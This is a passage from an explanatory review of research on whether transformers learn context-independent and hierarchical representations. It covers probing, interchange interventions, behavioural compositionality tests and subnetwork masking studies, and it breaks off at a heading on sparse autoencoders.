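Two later studies suggest that neither the delay nor the preference for hierarchy comes from the transformer's design alone. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five training objectives. Only language modelling, in which the network predicts every word of the statement as well as the question, consistently led to hierarchical generalisation. Several earlier studies had trained networks to predict only the output. The paper also compared grammars that could have generated the training data, weighing each one's fit to the data against its simplicity. Transformers tended to generalise hierarchically when a hierarchical grammar balanced the two best, and failed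 to do so in a case where a linear grammar did. Transformers thus tend to favour the rule that describes the data briefly and accurately, much as in the measure of Elmoznino and colleagues.

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) varied the training data for networks that had to form questions and copy statements. Some of the copied statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "the dog that can't bark will run". This structure, called centre embedding, makes the nearest noun an unreliable guide to a verb's subject. Without such statements, none of 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule. When all the copied statements had centre embedding, the networks strongly favoured the rule.

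With a mixture of statements, many runs swung back and forth between the rules, even though their in-domain accuracy stayed perfect. The runs that settled ended at either 100% or 0% on the test sentences, depending on the random seed. Qin and colleagues attribute structural grokking to competition between the rules, because networks trained on only one kind of statement adopted the matching rule without a long delay. The networks applied the hierarchical rule only to sentence structures they had seen when the centre-embedded statements had fewer than five different structures, but reliably applied it to new ones when there were 50 or more.

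### Changing the structure directly

Researchers can test whether tree-like representations cause better generalisation by making a network more tree-like and checking whether it generalises better. *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization* (Nandi, Manning and Murty, 2025) does this by adding a term to the training objective. In a left-to-right language model, the vector at each word summarises the sentence so far. For the phrase "red apples" in "she sold red apples yesterday", the new term pushes the vector at "apples" towards a right angle with the one at "sold", just before the phrase, and the vector at "yesterday" towards a right angle with the one at "apples". The term encourages this independence for phrases in a supplied syntax tree and discourages it for other ways of splitting the sentence.

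They applied the term to only two of the eight attention heads in one layer, and accuracy on the test sentences rose sharply:

| Task | Ordinary training | With the added term |
|---|---|---|
| Forming questions | 42.1% | 99.6% |
| Changing tense | 47.2% | 90.4% |

For questions, accuracy levelled off after about 43,000 steps, compared with 460,000 in ordinary training.

The term also helped a 16-layer model trained on news text. On SyntaxGym, a set of grammar tests, the model's score rose from 71.9 to 80.0. It was 71.8 with randomly generated trees, so the gain depended on the right trees. On BLiMP, a second set of tests, the score rose from 72.2 to 74.8 with the right trees and to 73.4 with random ones, so nearly half of that gain did not depend on the right trees.

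These experiments show that the added term improves generalisation, but the term both makes phrases more independent of their context and gives the network information about where the phrases are. Three earlier methods that supply syntax trees in other ways scored between 80.2 and 82.5 on SyntaxGym, so the information in the trees may matter more than the independence.

Nandi and colleagues also recovered trees from each layer of the 16-layer model. The match with the supplied syntax was close to random in the first layer, reached an F1 score of about 95 in layer 12, where they had applied the term, and was nearly random again by the last layer. Measuring only the last layer would have missed the tree structure. The model seems to build a tree-like representation and then convert it into something more useful for predicting the next word.

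The benefits were smaller in Sheared Llama, a larger language model (1.3 billion parameters) that had already been trained on a great deal of text. When Nandi and colleagues continued training it on the news text, the added term raised its SyntaxGym score from 83.9 to 85.5 and its BLiMP score from 80.7 to 81.9. They suspect that a network is hard to reorganise after large-scale training. In a separate test, they trained the model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy on MoNLI, a dataset that exposes shortcuts, fell from 50.3% to 1.9% after ordinary training but only to 43.5% with the added term.

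*StructLens* (2026) looks for trees in pretrained models without changing them. It links a model's token vectors into a tree by keeping the strongest connections, then measures how often connected groups of tokens are also neighbours in the text. It reports a distinctive pattern in the middle layers. But a chain, in which each token connects only to the next, gets the maximum score of 1. In the paper's example of a branching tree with seven tokens, only one of the six connected groups of four is made up of neighbours. A high score therefore shows that a model groups nearby words, which it could do without nesting phrases inside one another.

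## Both properties tested inside one small transformer

Tree scores compare the vectors a network ends up with, so they don't show whether the network computed the whole from its parts. Ferry and colleagues tested this more directly by editing the vectors of parts inside a small transformer and checking what happened to the vector of the whole. They also tested contextual independence in the same kind of network.

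### Boards instead of images

The inputs are square boards of 8 × 8 or 10 × 10 tokens, which stand in for images. One of ten background tokens fills the board, and one or more objects lie on top. The simplest objects, called root objects, are fixed 3 × 3 patterns drawn from a set of ten object tokens. The ten roots share tokens, so a single token is not enough to identify its root. Five composite objects each consist of four roots in a 2 × 2 arrangement.

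The training procedure replaces some tokens with an "unknown" token, and the network has to restore the originals without ever receiving labels for the objects. The network has three blocks with two attention heads each, and it represents each token as a vector of 64 numbers. Most transformers add a token's position to its vector, but this one receives the position separately, as a list of 32 numbers that stays the same throughout the calculation. In the median run, the network fully restored every held-out board with one root and 91% of those with two.

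During the attention steps, tokens from the same root developed similar vectors, even when the tokens were different. The same token developed different vectors in different roots. By the end of the last block, the vectors were grouped by token again, which suits the task of naming the missing token. At the attention steps where similarity within roots was strongest, a linear probe trained to identify the root from visible tokens also identified it perfectly from hidden ones. The tokens of a root therefore share something that marks the root, which we can call the root code.

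### Swapping root codes

A probe can read information that a network does not use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives an example from networks that process sequences of brackets. Probes could read how deeply the brackets were nested, but the networks did not need that information for the task. Ferry and colleagues therefore used interchange interventions to test whether their network used the root code:

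1. Give the network two boards with the same layout, one with root A and one with root B, and hide the same token of the root on both.
2. Stop both calculations at the same stage.
3. Exchange the parts of the two hidden tokens' vectors that seem to carry the root code.
4. Let both calculations finish and see which tokens the network restores.

If later layers use the exchanged part as a sign of the root, the network should restore B's token on A's board and A's token on B's board. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of explaining language models, counts each such match between prediction and output as one piece of evidence for a hypothesis about the network, so supporting the hypothesis takes many swaps.

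Ferry and colleagues first swapped individual units, starting with the ones that a probe relied on most to tell A from B. On average, they had to swap about 18 of the 64 units before the network favoured the other root's token. They then swapped directions. To find these, they trained a classifier to separate A from B, took the direction it used, removed that direction from all the vectors and repeated the process on what was left. For a direction w of length 1, the swap changes A's vector to

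z_A + (w·z_B − w·z_A) w

This gives A's vector the same component along w as B's vector and leaves everything at right angles to w unchanged. (*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the general method as rotating both vectors, swapping the chosen part and rotating back.) Swapping one direction was enough in most of the cases where the network could be misled. The average of 18 units comes only from cases where both methods succeeded with fewer than 30 swaps, so it probably understates how many units the code is spread across.

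Ferry and colleagues tested whether the swaps only moved a token's identity from one board to the other, as they would if B's vector already contained the answer. They replaced B's vector with the average vector of many tokens from root B. This average marks the root but no particular token, and the effect was only slightly weaker.

They also found that the effect of an edit depended on when in the calculation it was made. Probes could identify the root almost perfectly after the first attention step, yet editing a single token had its strongest effect around the last one. One explanation is that later attention steps repair early edits by copying the correct root code from the object's other tokens. When Ferry and colleagues edited all the object's tokens together, early edits became much more effective, as this explanation predicts. Edits just before the output had little effect, so the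 network seems to stop using the root code before that point.

### Root and position

For contextual independence, the two factors are the root and the token's position within it, such as top left or centre. Together they determine the hidden token. Ferry and colleagues chose a stage just after the last attention step, where editing either factor changed the output. A probe trained to identify the root from eight of the nine positions also identified it perfectly from the ninth, whichever position they left out. Probes trained to identify position were right more than 80% of the time on a root left out of their training, compared with about 11% for guessing.

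The root code therefore looks the same at every position, while the position code may vary somewhat between roots. But the position probe learned from nine roots, so it could have succeeded even with low alignment. Ferry and colleagues did not report an alignment score, so the size of the interaction term is unknown.

The swaps with average vectors also suggest that the root and position codes can be recombined freely. An average over the tokens of root B favours no position, yet the network could still restore the token that B has at the hidden position. It must have combined B's root code with position information that was already in A's vector or came from elsewhere in the network.

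The final answer, however, depends on the combination of root and position. Each root is a random pattern, so the correct tokens form a table of 90 entries (ten roots times nine positions) that follows no simple rule. The network has to combine the two codes before it can output the token.

### From roots to composites

To test hierarchical abstraction, Ferry and colleagues needed a composite code, something in the vectors that marks which composite is on the board. At first, training hid only scattered tokens, and the networks did not develop composite codes that a linear probe could separate. Such codes were unnecessary because the visible tokens of a root are usually enough to work out a missing one.

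The composite codes appeared when training also hid whole roots. If all nine tokens of one root are missing, the network can infer that root only from the other three in the composite. Even then, probes could read the composite well from the hidden tokens but poorly from the visible ones. Swapping the codes confirmed that the network used them to restore missing roots. If composite A consists of roots a, b, c and d, and composite B consists of e, f, g and h, then replacing A's code with B's in the hidden tokens of a made the network restore e instead. The swap worked at the second attention step but had little effect later, although probes could still read the composite then.

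The main question is whether the network builds this code from the root codes, as a hierarchical network would, or directly from the tokens, as a flat one would. Ferry and colleagues tested this by editing the visible tokens' vectors just before the second attention step and then checking whether a probe could still read the composite from the hidden tokens.

In the necessity test, they replaced each root's code with a different root's by changing a single direction. Probes confirmed that the edit removed the correct root code but left the tokens' identities intact. A flat network could still have formed the composite code from those identities, but the composite code largely disappeared.

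In the sufficiency test, they instead replaced each visible token's vector with the average vector of its root, which kept the root code but removed the token's identity. The composite code still formed, whereas a flat network would have lost the information it needed. When they used the average of the wrong root, the composite code did not form correctly.

| Edit to the visible tokens | Token identities | Root codes | Correct composite code |
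|---|---|---|---|
| None | Present | Correct | Forms |
| Swap one direction | Present | Wrong | Mostly lost |
| Insert the correct root's average | Removed | Correct | Forms |
| Insert the wrong root's average | Removed | Wrong | Does not form |

The two tests are more convincing together than either would be alone. An edit can put a network into a state that never occurs naturally, so the composite code might disappear simply because the edit disrupted the calculation. But replacing whole vectors with averages is a much larger change than swapping one direction, and the code remained after that replacement when the root was correct. Both results held in all four runs that Ferry and colleagues tested. They checked for the composite code with probes but did not report whether the network still restored the missing root correctly after the edits.

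The network must also turn the composite code back into tokens. Ferry and colleagues propose that it first unpacks the composite into the code for the missing root, then combines that code with position to find each token. Removing the composite code from the hidden tokens sharply reduced how well probes could read the root code later on. In two of four runs, it did more damage than removing the root code at the same stage, and in the other two the damage was similar. Edits along random directions had little or no effect. This part of the evidence is weaker because the composite code was hard to edit without also disturbing the root code. There was also no sufficiency test, since a composite code cannot be unpacked without information about position.

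### A network that has to use words

Because finding these codes took many probes and edits, Ferry and colleagues built a second version of the network that had to express its representations in a small invented language. After processing a board, it produced a "sentence" of up to 16 words from a vocabulary of 128. It then had to restore the whole board from the sentence alone, starting with every token hidden. Training also rewarded it for using fewer words.

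Boards that shared a background or an object usually had the same word at the same place in their sentences. To test whether the words were independent of context, Ferry and colleagues compared the sentences for two boards that differed in only one property, such as the background, and noted which words changed. They then made the same change in the sentence for a board with a different object or layout. Across 500 edits of backgrounds, objects and object positions, the network generally produced the intended board from the edited sentence.

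They also wrote sentences from scratch by combining the typical words for a chosen background, object and position. The network correctly produced most of the more than 4,000 boards requested this way, although about 15% of the words in an average sentence differed from the ones it would have used.

These edits are a more direct test of recombination than probe transfer, because the network has to act on the new combination. But the design pushes the network towards reusable parts, since it allows few words and rewards using even fewer. The results show that a transformer can work with context-independent words when it has to, but they are little evidence about transformers without such a bottleneck. The tests also used boards with only root objects, so they do not test hierarchy.

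### How far the results reach

Ferry and colleagues describe their tests of the two properties as "qualitative case studies". The test of contextual independence covers one pair of factors at one stage of the calculation. The hierarchy has only two levels above the tokens, and the main evidence for it comes from four runs. Ferry and colleagues mention several replications but do not show the data.

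The held-out boards are also a limited test of generalisation, because they contain the same ten roots and five composites as the training boards, with new combinations of background, placement and hidden tokens. Ferry and colleagues take the good results on these boards as support for the idea that independent codes help generalisation, but they did not test new composites or compare the network with one that lacked independent codes.

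Another concern is that the network receives each token's place on the board separately. It still has to work out the position within a root, but receiving the place on the board may have made the codes easier to separate. It probably also made the edits cleaner, because replacing a token's vector did not remove its place on the board.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) found in *Transformers learn factored representations* that separate codes can develop without this help. They generated sequences from five independent hidden processes and gave each of the 432 combinations of the processes' outputs its own token. Nothing about a token showed that it had five parts. Representing every combination would take 242 dimensions, while representing each process separately would take only ten. In a trained four-layer transformer, 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variation, and the processes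 occupied subspaces that were nearly at right angles.

Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones, so that treating the processes as independent no longer gave the best predictions. The networks' representations still settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps and expanded only later. This suggests that training favours factorised representations at first, even when they make predictions somewhat less accurate. Shai and colleagues studied only how the representations were arranged, and did not swap parts of the representations to see how the network used them.

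### The conflict with masked-word training

Ferry and colleagues note that their findings contrast with the weak tree structure Murty and colleagues found after masked-word training. Both studies used self-supervised training, in which the network restores missing parts of its input. They differed in the data, the parts of the input they hid and how they measured hierarchy.

Murty and colleagues suspected that the two datasets, with 24,115 and 434 training sentences, were too small. English grammar is also far more varied than a world of ten roots and five composites. Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, show that masked training can produce a hierarchy when there is enough data. They generated 16-token sequences from a four-level tree, where each symbol produced two on the level below, and trained a four-layer transformer to restore one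 hidden token per sequence. With 131,072 or 262,144 sequences, its predictions came close to those of the exact algorithm for this task. The first layer's vectors contained information about the lowest level of the tree, and each further layer added a level.

This took about 1,000 passes through the data. When Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained the network to name the symbol at the top of the tree, it needed only about ten passes and fewer sequences. This difference could explain why Murty and colleagues' encoders became tree-like when trained to produce logical forms, but mostly did not when trained to fill in words from the same small datasets.

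The choice of what to mask during training may matter as much. Murty and colleagues masked 15% of the words at random, which is similar to the scattered masking with which Ferry and colleagues found no composite codes. People can often fill in a missing word from its neighbours without parsing the rest of the sentence.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues also hid only single tokens but still found a hierarchy, so hiding whole constituents is not always necessary. The results may differ because of how much a token's neighbours reveal about it. In Ferry and colleagues' boards, every root is a fixed pattern, so a few visible tokens usually determine a missing one. In the tree-structured sequences, a symbol can produce several different pairs, so a token's closest neighbour does not fully determine it, and the network can reduce the uncertainty by using higher levels of the tree. Both results fit the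 idea that networks develop higher-level representations when lower-level ones are not enough for the task.

| Study | Training data | Hidden during training | Evidence about hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murty and colleagues | 24,115 or 434 sentences | 15% of words | Little tree structure in final vectors |
| Ferry and colleagues | Boards made from 10 roots and 5 composites | Scattered tokens and whole roots | Composite codes that depend on root codes |
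| Garnier-Brun and colleagues | 131,072 or 262,144 sequences | One token in 16 | One more level of the tree readable at each layer |

A network like Ferry and colleagues' could build wholes from parts and still get a low tree score. The score is higher when the final vectors of a network's phrases do not depend on the surrounding words. In Ferry and colleagues' network, the clearest composite codes are in the hidden tokens of a missing root, and everything the network can infer about that root comes from its surroundings. The final vectors also group by token, because the root and composite codes matter only in the middle of the calculation. Neither study applied the other's measure, so nobody knows whether the masked-word encoders had a similar temporary hierarchy.

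The behaviour changes with far more training text, masked or not. Qin and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers did generalise hierarchically when they learned to form questions after training on large amounts of natural language, such as Wikipedia.

### Later tests of the same kind

Other studies have found a similar path from tokens to abstract representations and back. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) trained transformers to predict the last token of sentences from an artificial grammar. Each symbol could branch into two or three others, so the shape of the tree varied between sentences. Probes found the most abstract information in the middle layers, while the later layers refined the prediction, much as Ferry and colleagues' network compresses a board and then unpacks it. Parley tested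 the network on a tree shape that appeared in only about one in 8,000 training sentences, so the network could not have relied on a fixed arrangement of parts.

Allen-Zhu and Li had also trained 12-layer transformers on artificial grammars. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) reports that they found attention heads that collect information from the parts of a phrase to form the symbol for the whole. Attention patterns and probe results are consistent with a hierarchical code, but they do not replace the necessity and sufficiency tests.

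Researchers have tested contextual independence by intervening in much larger models. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, approximated the vectors of language models with tensor products of fillers and roles. Replacing a model's own vectors with these approximations left its behaviour largely unchanged. When they moved "clever" from the role of subject adjective to object adjective in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

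The approximation also worked for combinations it had not been fitted to. After being fitted to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, it correctly predicted the vectors for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. This is a form of probe transfer, with the role as the context. The language model itself had presumably encountered the combination before.

The study closest to Ferry and colleagues' is *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024), which examined vision transformers pretrained on large image collections. Lepori and colleagues trained them further to judge whether two objects had the same shape and colour, using 16 shapes and 16 colours. In the early layers of CLIP and DINOv2, the researchers could swap an object's shape without disturbing its colour, and vice versa. Later layers compared the two objects.

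To check that the comparison used these codes, they gave both objects the same new colour code, the sum of two existing ones, without changing the pixels. The model often switched its answer from "different" to "same". Random vectors did not have this effect, so the comparison is only partly independent of what it compares.

A harder task adds another level by showing the model two pairs of objects and asking whether both pairs show the same relation. Two "same" pairs match, and so do two "different" pairs. In the fifth layer of CLIP, Lepori and colleagues found one direction for "same" and one for "different", whatever the objects looked like. Adding the "different" direction to a "same" pair made the model treat it as a "different" pair. In deeper layers, probes could still decode the relation, but these edits stopped working, as they did in Ferry and colleagues' network.

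DINO, an older relative of DINOv2, did not show these stages on the harder task, and models trained from scratch scored no better than chance on it. Lepori and colleagues then added two terms to the training objective for the models trained from scratch. One encouraged separate codes for shape and colour, and the other encouraged attention first within objects, then within pairs and finally between pairs.

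| Added to training | Accuracy on the harder task | Accuracy on new shape–colour combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither term | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Separate codes | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Ordered stages | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Both | 94.1% | 77.4% |

On the simpler task of comparing two objects, either term alone was enough for a large improvement. The models learned the harder task, which requires building one relation on top of another, only with both terms.

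## What tests of behaviour and of subnetworks show

Probes and edits need access to a network's activations, which companies often don't provide for their best models. Behavioural tests need only inputs and outputs. Another kind of test also needs access to the network's internals, but it removes weights instead of reading activations. If a network computes two things with separate weights, removing the weights for one should leave the other intact.

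### Five behavioural tests

According to Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, researchers disagreed about whether networks are compositional partly because they meant different things by the word. They separated five questions:

- Systematicity: can a model combine familiar parts that never occurred together in training?
- Productivity: can it handle inputs longer than those in training?
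- Substitutivity: does its output stay the same when a synonym replaces a word?
- Localism: does it give the same answer when it works out a phrase in steps as when it does so all at once?
- Overgeneralisation: does it at first apply a rule to exceptions, like a learner of English who says "goed"?

Their test task, PCFG SET, uses an artificial language of operations on strings of letters. M-PCFGSET, from the tree-projection experiments, is a variant. In the input "append swap F G H , repeat I J", "swap" exchanges the first and last letters of F G H to give H G F, "repeat" turns I J into I J I J, and "append" joins the results into H G F I J I J. The language has perfect contextual independence because every operation means the same thing wherever it occurs, but a network trained on it may not treat the operations that way.

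Localism and substitutivity bear most directly on contextual independence. The localism test for "echo append C , prepend B , A" goes as follows:

1. Ask the model for "prepend B , A", which should give A B.
2. Insert its answer and ask for "append C , A B", which should give C A B.
3. Ask for "echo C A B", which repeats the last letter and should give C A B B.
4. Compare the final answer with the model's answer to the whole input at once.

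Like span contextual invariance, the test compares a phrase on its own with the same phrase inside a larger expression. A model passes if its two answers agree, even if they are wrong.

When a transformer solved problems one operation at a time, its answers matched its direct answers only 54% of the time. However, the strings in its training inputs never had more than five letters, and the intermediate answers often do. In a typical failure, a model could solve "reverse echo A B C D E" but not "reverse A B C D E E", which has the same answer. On shorter strings, the models applied single operations almost perfectly. Without the length problem, the transformer's stepwise answers should therefore have matched its direct answers about as often as the direct answers were right, which was 92% of the time. Most of the disagreement probably comes from long strings, but it still suggests that the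 network had not learned "reverse" as one operation for strings of any length.

For the substitutivity test, Hupkes and colleagues gave four operations synonyms, such as "swap_syn" for "swap". In the easy version, the synonym replaced the original in half of its occurrences. In the hard version, the synonym appeared in only 0.1% of the training examples, always as the only operation. The hard version resembles probe transfer, because the model is trained on the new word in one kind of context and tested on it in others. The transformer gave the same output with either word 98% of the time in the easy version and 90% in the hard one.

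A model can also produce the same output for both words because it has learned each one separately and gets both right. Hupkes and colleagues therefore looked at the pairs in the hard version where at least one answer was wrong. The transformer's outputs agreed for only 34% of these pairs. The average cosine distance between the input vectors for the two words was 0.37, compared with 0.08 in the easy version. The distance to other operations was about 0.78. Two words can thus have fairly different vectors and still usually have the same effect.

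The scores for all the tests, averaged over three runs, were:

| Test | Recurrent network | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 79% | 85% | 92% |
| Systematicity | 53% | 56% | 72% |
| Productivity | 30% | 31% | 50% |
| Substitutivity, easy | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| Substitutivity, hard | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| Localism | 46% | 59% | 54% |
| Overgeneralisation | 68% | 79% | 88% |

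The last row gives the largest share of exceptions to which a model applied the rule at any point in training.

The transformer's accuracy fell from 92% on the ordinary test to 72% on the systematicity test, which is surprising because the ordinary test already requires many new combinations. For the systematicity test, Hupkes and colleagues removed four pairs of adjacent operations, such as "swap repeat", from training. They suggest that the models learn common pairs as single units, a strategy that fails when a pair is new. These are older results from small networks, and Hupkes and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions about the three architectures from them.

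### Matching fragments of a calculation

A similar suspicion arose about large language models. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) described calculations as graphs in which each node is an intermediate result. To work out 7 × 49, for example, one multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes down the 3 and carries the 6, then multiplies 7 by 4 and adds the 6 to get 34, which gives 343. Their tasks were multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the highest sum without taking any two that are next to each other in the list.

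GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and accuracy on all three tasks fell towards zero as the problems got larger. Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the same sizes but failed on larger ones, even when its training examples spelled out every step.

They concluded that transformers match familiar fragments of a calculation instead of learning the general procedure. The partial calculations needed for problems the models got right had appeared more often in training than those needed for problems they got wrong. When the models correctly multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, their written steps contained at least one mistake 82% of the time.

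Both findings have other possible explanations. Fragments that are common in training may also be easier. If a model gives a right answer after wrong steps, it did not get the answer from those steps alone, but it could have computed the answer in some other way. Dziri and colleagues had no access to the activations, so they could not check.

They also gave a theoretical argument. If a model makes an independent mistake in a fraction ε of its steps and never recovers, it completes n steps correctly with probability

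(1 − ε)ⁿ

A model with 99% accuracy per step would finish 100 steps correctly 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. With 99.99% accuracy, it would finish 500 steps correctly 95% of the time. Recovering from errors also helps. If a model goes wrong with probability ε at each step and, once wrong, gets back on track with probability c at each step, its accuracy on very long problems is at most c/(c + ε). When ε is 1%, this limit is 9% if c is 0.1%, but 90% if c is 9%. Dziri and colleagues assumed that c is much smaller than ε, but this may not be true of a model that checks its work.

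The formula applies equally well to a person who knows long multiplication but sometimes makes mistakes, so lower accuracy on larger problems is poor evidence that a model is matching fragments.

Later models can multiply larger numbers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that frontier models' accuracy stayed above 50% up to eight-digit multiplication, while smaller models collapsed at four digits and all models failed at 15. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit products, and multiplying two eight-digit numbers takes 64. If these products were the only source of error and failed independently, GPT-4's 59% on three-digit numbers would imply an error rate of about 6% per product, and 50% at eight digits would imply about 1%. At that rate, a model would get about 9% of 15-digit problems right. A lower error rate with no change of method could explain much of the pattern.

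*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) found lower limits in models including Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025. It measured difficulty as the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits. Accuracy was often close to zero when this product was above 100, its value for two five-digit numbers without zeros. The models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, so the errors came mainly from the calculation. *Close enough?* (2026) found that the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, fell as the amount of carrying increased, and carrying is the step that makes one digit of the answer depend on the others.

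*MultiZebraLogic* (2025) cites a score of 88% for OpenAI's o3-mini on large logic puzzles, such as those with four houses and six attributes. In its own tests, adding five irrelevant clues to puzzles of a similar size lowered o3-mini's accuracy by about 15 percentage points. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) tested a small Qwen3 model that solved 98% of the easiest puzzles but none of those with at least 10¹⁰ possible solutions. When the model only had to translate the clues for a separate solving program, the two together solved about half of the hardest group. But the model could write no more than 4,096 tokens at a time, which may have been too few for the hard puzzles.

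None of these scores comes from the strongest models of late 2026. Later models have far exceeded the limits that Dziri and colleagues found in 2023, although those tested still made errors when multiplying large numbers.

### Why behaviour does not settle the mechanism

Neither success nor failure on a task establishes which representations a network has, for the reasons Vegner and colleagues gave. Their examples include several well-known tests.

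Vegner and colleagues use three levels of systematicity, proposed by Hadley, to judge how much a success shows. A weakly systematic learner handles new combinations as long as each word is in a position it has occupied before. A quasi-systematic learner can also do this inside embedded clauses, and a strongly systematic one can use words in new positions. They think the systematicity test in PCFG SET requires only the weak level, because most operations have probably appeared in most positions during training. If so, a model could get a perfect score even if it had a separate code for "swap" in each position.

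A transformer trained on taxi routes in Manhattan predicted the next turn extremely well, but the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible roads. When researchers forced it to take detours, it produced far fewer valid routes.

Failures on these tests are just as ambiguous. COGS, which asks models to turn sentences into logical formulas, seemed to show that transformers could not handle new sentence structures. A revised version, ReCOGS, changed how the formulas were written but not what they meant, and the same models did much better. In another experiment that Vegner and colleagues discuss, researchers could decode the factors behind a task from a transformer's activations, yet the model failed on new combinations of them. It succeeded only after the researchers added a second network that received the decoded factors directly.

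In *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, Duneau (2025) similarly distinguishes a model whose internal structure is compositional from one that only computes a compositional function. Duneau adapted four of the five tests to models that have a component for each word and connect the components according to the grammar. One version used neural networks and the other quantum circuits. Their scores were within 5% of each other on productivity and substitutivity but at least 10% apart on systematicity. Two models designed with reusable parts can therefore differ in how well they handle new combinations.

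### Removing the weights for one subroutine

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for compositional structure in a network's weights. In one task, a network receives four images, each with two shapes, and has to pick the odd one out. In three of the images, one shape is inside the other and touches it. The fourth breaks this rule. The network could detect "inside" and "contact" separately and combine the results, or learn a single template for the combination.

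The test has four steps:

1. Train the network on the combined task and freeze its weights.
2. Learn a mask that keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero, so that the remaining subnetwork detects "inside" regardless of contact.
3. Test the subnetwork on problems that depend on "inside" and on problems that depend on "contact". It should do better on the first kind.
4. Restore the full network, remove the weights that the mask had kept, and run both tests again. The network should now do better on "contact".

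The mask minimises

error on "inside" problems + λ × number of weights kept

where λ sets how strongly the training favours small subnetworks. Ordinary training cannot adjust a strict choice between keeping and removing a weight, so each mask entry starts as a number between 0 and 1, and training gradually pushes it towards one end.

The image tasks used the three possible pairs of "inside", "contact" and "number" (how many shapes there are). Lepori and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on them, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50. They excluded a vision transformer because it never reached 90% accuracy. For language, they trained BERT-Small, a four-layer transformer, to find the ungrammatical sentence among four. One task tested subject-verb agreement, and the other tested agreement of pronouns such as "himself" and "themselves". In each language task, the two subroutines check whether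 each of the two words that must agree is singular or plural. All but one of the included networks scored over 99% on their combined task.

The table shows how many subroutines gave statistically significant results at the 5% level:

| Network | Subroutines | Subnetwork differed between the two tests | Network differed after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Wide ResNet50 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
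| BERT-Small | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The third column is weak evidence, because masks also found such subnetworks in untrained networks with random weights. Removing those subnetworks did not have the predicted effect. In a random ResNet50, performance on both subroutines fell to chance, and in a random BERT-Small, the subroutine that should have done worse often did better than the other. Removal is therefore a better test, and its results differed significantly between trained and random networks for seven of the ten subroutines in ResNet50 and BERT-Small.

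The comparison somewhat favours the trained networks. For each trained network, Lepori and colleagues tried up to 24 settings for the mask and chose the one that caused the most selective damage on validation data. They then reused these settings for the random networks.

Modularity also varied within a network. In ResNet50s trained on "number" and "contact", removing the "contact" subnetwork mainly hurt performance on "contact", but removing the "number" subnetwork did not clearly hurt one more than the other.

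Lepori and colleagues measured how much the subnetworks overlapped in one ResNet50 trained on "inside" and "number". They divided the number of weights the subnetworks shared by the number in at least one of them. Three separately learned masks for "inside" overlapped by 96% to 99%, depending on the layer. The three for "number" overlapped by only 13% to 52%, so the method did not find one definite set of weights for that subroutine. The overlap between the two subroutines was lower in every layer, at 3% to 32%.

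Starting from pretrained weights made the subnetworks of BERT-Small more consistently modular in all the language tasks. In ResNet50, pretraining brought no clear benefit. But BERT-Small was pretrained on general text, whereas ResNet50 was pretrained only on images from the three tasks, so the different results may come from the variety of the data rather than from a difference between language and vision.

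### Separate weights and shared directions

This modular independence is a property of how a network computes its factors, not of how it represents them, which is what the alignment score measures. A network can have modular independence without a high alignment score, or the reverse. For example, when layout A is rotated by 45 degrees, colour and shape have perfectly consistent directions, but both units carry both factors. If the units read the same pixels, most of their weights may contribute to both colour and shape, and no mask could then remove only one.

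Conversely, a network could recognise red squares and red circles with two unrelated sets of weights. A mask for colour would include both sets, and removing them might leave shape recognition intact. The network would pass the test without having a general representation of red.

The test used by Lepori and colleagues would not reveal this problem, because they train the mask for "inside" on images with and without contact. Their final tests also check "inside" only in images where the shapes touch. A stricter test would train the mask only on images where the shapes touch and then test the subnetwork on images where they do not, as in probe transfer.

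Unlike shared directions, modularity gives a subroutine its own weights, which a person can study separately and can change or remove with less risk to the rest of the network. The test also shows that the full network depends on these weights.

Lepori and colleagues describe earlier work by Csordás and colleagues, who used similar masks and found separate subnetworks for addition and multiplication in one network. But on datasets of compositional commands and mathematics problems, subnetworks that solved one part of the data often failed on another. Csordás and colleagues did not look for the weights behind a specific operation, such as a general "repeat", so their networks may still have contained such reusable subroutines.

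## Contextual independence and hierarchy in the features of large models

Most of the tests so far started from parts researchers had chosen in advance, such as colours, shapes and grammatical roles. To interpret a large model, researchers also have to find parts that nobody thought to look for. The main tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), although in late 2026 several researchers argued that the model's own neurons work well enough.

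### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

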